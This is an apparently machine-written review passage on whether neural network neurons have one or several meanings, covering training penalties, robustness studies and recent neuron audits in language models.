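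A more basic problem is that φ measures rarity. An on-off neuron that fires on a fraction p of inputs scores (1 − p)/p when active. A neuron with one meaning that fires on 1 percent of inputs scores 99. A neuron that fires for four unrelated features, each present in one input out of 10,000, scores 2,499. The penalty would therefore target the neuron with four meanings first.

To check the score, the researchers selected neurons that seemed specific to one labelled category, such as a programming language. These neurons usually scored much higher on that category than on others, and higher than random neurons did on their best category. So φ rises when a selective neuron fires, but this doesn't show that a neuron with a high score has only one meaning.

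The penalty also acts on the outputs of whole transformer blocks, which are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. So even if the penalty works as intended, the experiment doesn't test whether MLP neurons should share features.

### Encouraging single meanings

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*. Contrastive learning trains an image network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same image and different vectors to different images. The usual losses depend only on the dot products between these vectors, so rotating the features doesn't change the loss, as in a purely linear network.

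The researchers put a ReLU on the output, so no coordinate can be negative. This removes most of the freedom to rotate. For example, rotating the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) together by 45 degrees gives one of them a negative coordinate. In their experiments, about 90 percent of the coordinates were zero for any one image, and the images that activated a coordinate belonged to the same class more often than before.

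This method changes the network's output but keeps the loss formula, so strictly speaking it changes the architecture. In practice, it uses a contrastive loss, a form of cross-entropy in which the network has to pick out the matching copy among other images. A cross-entropy loss is therefore compatible with more selective coordinates.

Their theory explains the result only when there are enough coordinates. They prove that, with as many coordinates as underlying classes, giving each class its own coordinate minimises a simplified squared loss. If there are n equally common classes and only k < n coordinates, a case the theorem doesn't cover, the minimum of this loss is n − k, apart from a constant, and every way of dividing the classes among the coordinates reaches it. Squared error produced the same tie in the one-hot calculation.

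Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) wrote *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* in response to *Learning from Emergence*. They found no consistent relationship between model size and a measure of monosemanticity based on a neuron's weights and bias. They then added a penalty to preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The penalty discourages correlations between activations z and is written ‖zzᵀ − I‖², where I is the identity matrix.

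With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the share of acceptable answers on a toxicity test rose from 44 to 56 percent for the 7-billion-parameter base Llama 2, but only from 56 to 57 percent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. An L1 penalty did worse on Llama 2, reaching 50 percent, but slightly better on Llama 3, reaching 58 percent.

However, neurons can have decorrelated activations and still have several meanings each. In the earlier example of rotated directions, both neurons respond to both features, but the activations are still at right angles. For activations of length 1, the penalty is the same as for two neurons with one meaning each. Yan and colleagues may have found a useful way to reduce overfitting in preference training, but we can't tell from their measure whether the neurons ended up with fewer meanings.

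A third penalty changed a network without affecting how selective its units were. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) trained image transformers on cross-entropy plus a term that makes neighboring units on an imaginary grid have similar weights. They scored each unit by how unevenly its activation was spread over 100 image classes. A score of 1 means the unit responds to only one class. The average score was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with it.

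The penalty did change the circuits, though. With it, the 16 units most active for a class had 2.79 times as much effect on the prediction as 16 random units, up from 1.68 times without it. Accuracy fell from 61.2 to 59.6 percent. The penalty acts on the output weights of the attention layers and doesn't directly discourage a unit from responding to several classes, so the null result isn't evidence against other changes to the objective. Still, circuits can become clearer while units stay just as mixed, and this might also happen in weight-sparse language models.

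### Clean features and noisy data

Even if mixed neurons lower the training loss, they could do worse on new or corrupted data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) by training simple classifiers on the outputs of frozen image networks, after replacing some of the training labels with wrong ones. They compared ordinary contrastive features with non-negative contrastive features and with features from a sparse autoencoder. The table shows each classifier's accuracy in percent on correctly labelled images from ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes.

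| Wrong training labels | Ordinary features | Non-negative features | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 66.8 | 66.1 |
| 30% | 60.1 | 63.8 | 60.7 |
| 60% | 54.9 | 60.8 | 58.6 |
| 90% | 34.5 | 48.1 | 45.7 |

With correct labels, the three kinds of features were nearly equal, though on CIFAR-100, another set of images, the non-negative features were 1.8 percentage points worse. The advantage of non-negative features grew with the number of wrong labels. They also improved accuracy when the researchers added strong random noise to the images, reaching 33.3 percent compared with 28.9.

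These features are only relatively "monosemantic". On average, 12.3 percent of the images that activated a non-negative coordinate came from its most common class, compared with 7.2 percent for the autoencoder and 1.0 percent for ordinary features. We would expect the 1.0 percent figure if every image counted as activating every coordinate, so sparsity may explain much of the difference. A coordinate that represented a texture found in many classes would also look mixed on this measure.

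In fine-tuning with a tenth of the usual training images, adding a ReLU to the features lowered training accuracy from 88.5 to 83.6 percent but raised validation accuracy from 49.2 to 52.9 percent. With all the images, training accuracy fell by 1.3 points and validation accuracy rose by 0.5 points. The more selective features fitted the training data less closely but generalised better. This suggests that a training objective could favour mixed features even where selective ones are more useful after training.

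Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model with a method that makes the activations in the added weights sparse. On a sentiment task, accuracy was 94.8 percent, compared with 92.8 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. The average unsafe-content score, assigned by a separate model, was 3.5 instead of 7.9. On general instructions, the scores were almost equal, at 6.0 and 6.1. The researchers used sparsity as a stand-in for monosemanticity and did not check what individual neurons meant.

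Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. It compares a clean feature, x₁, with a mixed one, x₁ − x₂, on the task of deciding whether x₁ is larger than x₂. They prove that the mixed feature separates the classes better when labels are correct, but that the clean one does better once at least a quarter of the labels are wrong. Their measure of separation is the distance between the class averages divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so it depends on the units. Halving x₁ − x₂ gives a classifier the same information, but it doubles the measure and puts the mixed feature ahead at every noise level. The measure can also rank the mixed feature below the clean one, even though x₁ − x₂ alone determines the correct answer.

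### Whether the two lines of work conflict

One group expects monosemantic neurons to hurt large models and the other expects them to help, but their results mostly don't conflict because the studies measure different things. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points out that researchers rely on proxies because nobody knows the true feature directions in real models. It does not treat monosemanticity as a formally defined property. The proxies in the studies above include rare activations, uncorrelated activations, sparsity and agreement with image classes, and a network could improve on one of these while getting worse on another.

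The two lines of work also differ in their networks and goals. The robustness results mainly concern the output features of image networks, and some come from an autoencoder that leaves the original neurons unchanged. The Pythia experiments changed the residual stream during pretraining and measured accuracy on ordinary questions. Sharing neurons could help a language model fit its training text even if cleaner features help an image classifier cope with wrong labels. Neither line of work has established whether cross-entropy makes MLP neurons in a language model more or less polysemantic.

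### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have compared the neurons of the same sparse network trained on cross-entropy and on MSE. A small experiment with planted features could do this, and the neurons should differ greatly between the two losses if some features are much more common than others.

In the earlier example of a one-hot layer with 100 neurons for 1,000 features of word-like frequency, cross-entropy favours giving only the 20 most common features their own neurons. Under squared error, the best layer has 99 neurons with one feature each and one neuron for the other 901. This is because, for any two neurons, giving one only the most common feature they cover and the other all the rest never raises the squared error.

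| Arrangement | Neurons with one feature | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for cross-entropy | 20 | 1.01 | 0.39 |
| Best for squared error | 99 | 2.03 | 0.31 |

Experimenters should start some networks in each of these arrangements and others at random, and vary the learning rate. If the loss determines the grouping, neurons that begin with one feature should take on more under cross-entropy and keep just the one under squared error. If the networks mostly stay near their starting points under both losses, the training path matters more. Experimenters would have to hold the firing strength constant, because otherwise one neuron could represent different features at different strengths. They should also report how many features the layer can tell apart, because the second arrangement has far more single-feature neurons but can't distinguish between 901 of the features.

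The next step would be to test a language model. Researchers could freeze a trained model, replace one MLP layer with a sparse one, and train only the new layer to predict the next token. One version would use cross-entropy, and the other the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual next token. They would train each version with 256 and with 8,192 neurons, and with one and with eight neurons active at a time. They would then describe a random sample of neurons from each layer, test the descriptions at both weak and strong activations, and check whether features that share a neuron predict similar tokens.

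If the narrow layers had many more mixed neurons under cross-entropy than under squared error, and the wide layers had few under either, Bricken and colleagues would be right about the loss, but only for layers with too few neurons. If the narrow layers were equally mixed under both losses, the shortage of neurons or the training path would be a better explanation.

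## How many meanings neurons have in ordinary language models

The cross-entropy argument is meant to explain why neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, but researchers disagree about how common such neurons are in models trained in the usual way. In 2023, researchers using sparse probing found clear examples of both monosemantic neurons and superposition. In other work that year, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' 512-neuron layer scored 0 on their 14-point interpretability scale, as Cammarata recalls, and researchers on a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. By late 2026, he and several other researchers had concluded that most neurons have one main function, but they don't all count functions in the same way.

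### Small circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features as the units of circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about 459,000 neurons. In their main task, the model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". Some sentences had a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the units by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, and 40 more pairs to test the ranking.

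To test the circuit, the researchers left the top-ranked units unchanged and set the others to their average activations. If the circuit is good, the model should still score the right verb above the wrong one by about the same margin. They also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's units to their averages, which should remove that margin.

Two choices made neurons do much better than in earlier comparisons. Earlier researchers had often used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, W_out h, which has no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues used the activations h instead, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller. They also estimated each neuron's effect with a newer method, RelP, instead of the usual integrated gradients. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between two sets of activations, while RelP needs only one backward pass through a version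 of the model that replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that matches it on the current input. With RelP, about 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores, so circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of autoencoder features.

But as with the small circuits in sparse models, this does not show that each neuron has only one meaning. A neuron that signals a plural subject here could do something unrelated in computer code. Matching autoencoder features does not prove it either, since Arora and colleagues note that learned features can be polysemantic.

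They also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons that influenced the answer to this question, selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. This is good evidence that the neuron has a consistent role within this task, but all 50 questions concern state capitals, and the other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit may be harder to describe.

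### Why the sign of an activation matters

Arora and colleagues label each neuron in a circuit with a plus or minus sign because the sign can change its role. Llama 3.1 and many other current models use the gated function SwiGLU, which gives each neuron two sets of incoming weights. One set produces a number g and the other a number u, and the activation is

h = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g × sigmoid(g).

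When g is large and positive, SiLU(g) is close to g and the gate is open. When g is well below zero, SiLU(g) is close to zero and the gate is nearly closed. So the sign of a strong activation usually depends on u. In the table, w is the neuron's outgoing weight vector.

| g | u | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7.86 | Adds 7.86w |
| 4 | −2 | −7.86 | Subtracts 7.86w |
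| −4 | 2 | −0.14 | Almost none |
| −4 | −2 | 0.14 | Almost none |

A negative activation pushes the prediction in the opposite direction from a positive one. If a neuron fires positively for A and negatively for B, later layers can distinguish the two, so the grouping is not ambiguous. The opposite pairs in the toy networks worked the same way. ReLU neurons cannot separate meanings by sign, and GELU neurons, whose activations never go below about −0.17, barely can.

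Counting the two poles separately makes sense for someone who wants to know what a neuron does, but the result is a claim about poles rather than neurons. A neuron with one meaning at each pole counts as two clean poles, even though it has two meanings, which may be unrelated. If 90 percent of poles were clean and these were distributed at random, 81 percent of neurons would have two clean poles, but many of those neurons could still be polysemantic in the usual sense.

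A one-hot layer of k neurons that fire at a fixed strength has 2k states if each neuron can fire with either sign. With 100 neurons and 1,000 equally common features, the lowest possible cross-entropy then falls from 2.30 to ln 5 ≈ 1.61, and each pole (one sign of one neuron) covers five features. The argument still holds, but for poles instead of neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated functions may have let models represent more features without making their activations less sparse.

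### One main job for most poles

Cammarata bases his estimate for Qwen3-32B on what he calls preliminary audits. Roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. These numbers depend on what counts as one job and how much weight weaker activations get. For example, one neuron fires strongly for the Titanic and more weakly for other voyages and for steam engines.

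He attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new meanings that branch off from old ones. A neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a passage that thezvi quotes, he argues that researchers should treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, which is a looser standard than monosemanticity. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda has said that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

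A determined researcher can find a connection between almost any two things, so the connections need testing. Some of Cammarata's are easy to check. One neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on URLs in base64, and the decoded URLs contained "pr" words. Others are more open to interpretation, such as the V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts. A useful control would mix the strongest examples of two random neurons, present them as a single neuron, and count how often the same audit finds one main job.

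In a second audit, Cammarata estimates that about 70 percent of 500 randomly sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. His 2023 figure of 1.7 percent was for the same model, which has 307,200 neurons. The model hasn't changed, so the whole increase must come from better tools and a different standard. The low scores in 2023 were therefore weak evidence that neurons have many meanings, since researchers can fail to describe a neuron whose single meaning is subtle.

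The figures of 70 and 90 percent are also hard to compare. GPT-2 XL uses GELU, so the negative pole of its neurons matters little. Qwen3-32B is newer, and its roughly 1.6 million neurons should make any shortage of neurons less severe.

Cammarata's work on image networks provides more evidence about shortages. He trained versions of Inception v1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated things. He also reports that almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after architectural changes that helped the deeper layers learn. The network's size and training data stayed the same.

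This is evidence that architecture can matter a lot, and that a network with too few neurons may group similar things first. Cross-entropy favours this when similar features lead to similar predictions. But an image classifier of this kind only has to distinguish about 1,000 classes, and the last layer of Inception v1 has 1,024 neurons. A language model has far more to predict, so it may run out of similar features to combine.

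### Grouping a neuron's firings by their causes and effects

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed Cammarata's essay with a more technical study of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers traced which earlier parts of the network caused a neuron to fire and how later parts used its output, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one whose effects far outweighed the rest, though the researchers say some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

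Grouping firings this way can reveal that two very different texts involve the same computation, but a dominant mode can hide a rare one. For example, one neuron fires mostly for Colorado and rarely for tornadoes. If such a neuron fired 990 times for Colorado and ten times for tornadoes, explaining it as a Colorado neuron would account for nearly all of its effect but be wrong for all ten tornado passages.

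Tigges and colleagues also used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage was one the neuron fired on or random text. Where a neuron fired strongly, predicted activations also undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage from removing it. The descriptions clearly contain information about the neurons. However, random text is easy to rule out because most of it has nothing to do with the neuron. An accurate description can also list several meanings, so high scores don't show that a neuron has only one.

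Strong firings matter most in this model. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts raised the loss by 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the increase in loss to 23 open models. As the Gemma 3 models grew, the share of neurons they needed on each token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

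These percentages are also the share of tokens on which an average neuron is kept. In the largest Gemma 3 model, that is about one token in five, far too often for a neuron that represents only a narrow subject such as Colorado. Many neurons may have a broad meaning, perhaps grammatical, or may contribute weakly for many different reasons. The test keeps the strongest activations, so it may also keep neurons that the prediction doesn't need. A description of a neuron's strongest activations may therefore omit much of its activity, as in the softmax linear unit models.

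Methods that group only the inputs can give much higher counts. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks down the conditions that activate a neuron and clusters them by meaning. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the method without its refinement step found about five clusters per neuron. Some clusters may be related or lead to the same prediction, so the average neuron does not necessarily have five unrelated functions.

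### What a neuron adds to the prediction

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute as well as what makes them fire. A neuron's activation changes with the context, but its outgoing weights are fixed, so it can only add or subtract multiples of the same vector.

To interpret these vectors, they used the J-lens, a tool that estimates how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would affect the final layer, then converts that effect into scores for tokens. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving neuron outputs to other layers. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

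The main example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that promotes the token "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These contexts have almost nothing in common, so the neuron would look polysemantic from a list of them, but its contribution is the same in both. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. The gate is open only when the activation is negative, so the neuron promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector.

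The percentage is a share of sampled cases, so it doesn't mean that 99 percent of neurons are monosemantic. The J-lens also translates everything into tokens, but a neuron might write information that only a later layer uses, such as whether a quotation is still open. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* points out that the space of concepts the lens describes is meant to approximate the one inside the model but isn't identical to it. If the lens misses part of a neuron's contribution, it may also miss a second concept the neuron represents.

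### Several meanings at once or in different contexts

This finding is relevant to the cross-entropy argument even though that argument concerns features that never occur together. A neuron for Korean text and citations would rarely need to represent both at once, but its contribution can still contain both. In the original example, the layer doesn't distinguish A from B, so the neuron for both raises the probabilities of tokens a and b every time it fires. Its output vector therefore combines two unrelated predictions even when only A is present.

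If the J-lens can detect such combinations, Shone and Dunlap's result suggests that neurons like the one in the original example are rare in the models they studied. It would also be evidence against superposition codes like the earlier one, in which each neuron raises the logits of 20 unrelated tokens.

The "John" neuron is easier to reconcile with cross-entropy. Suppose four contexts are equally common. Two are always followed by "John", one by token b and one by token c. The model's only information about the context comes from a single on-off neuron.

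| Neuron fires for | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Both "John" contexts | 0.347 |
| One "John" context and the context for b | 0.693 |
| One "John" context only | 0.824 |

Cross-entropy favours combining the two "John" contexts in one neuron, however unrelated they are, and directly rewards only differences that help predict the next token. The neuron then has several meanings if we count the contexts in which it fires, but only one if we count what it predicts.

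Switching a neuron off could still fail to reveal that it promotes unrelated tokens. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the logits of a Korean token and of the citation phrase "et al.", treated here as one token. In a Korean passage, the Korean token might start with a probability of 50 percent and "et al." with 0.002 percent. The neuron raises the first to 95 percent and the second to only 0.004 percent. Switching it off there would reveal its effect on Korean, and switching it off in a scientific paper would reveal its effect on citations. Neither test would reveal both effects, because in each text the rest of the network already makes one of the two tokens very unlikely.

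To rule out this kind of neuron, researchers would need to examine the whole output vector and compare the neuron's effects across many contexts. A few contexts are not enough if the second meaning is rare. If it accounts for one in 1,000 of the neuron's strong firings, a random sample of 20 of them will miss it about 98 percent of the time.

The choice of text matters for the same reason. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this issue for Goodfire's results and notes that researchers want interpretability partly to predict how models will behave in unfamiliar situations. A neuron may have one meaning in ordinary web text and another in text the audit did not include.

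Researchers could also describe each neuron accurately and still miss what neurons do in combination. In Nanda's example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects takes part in a plan for world domination when it fires together with a neuron for socks.
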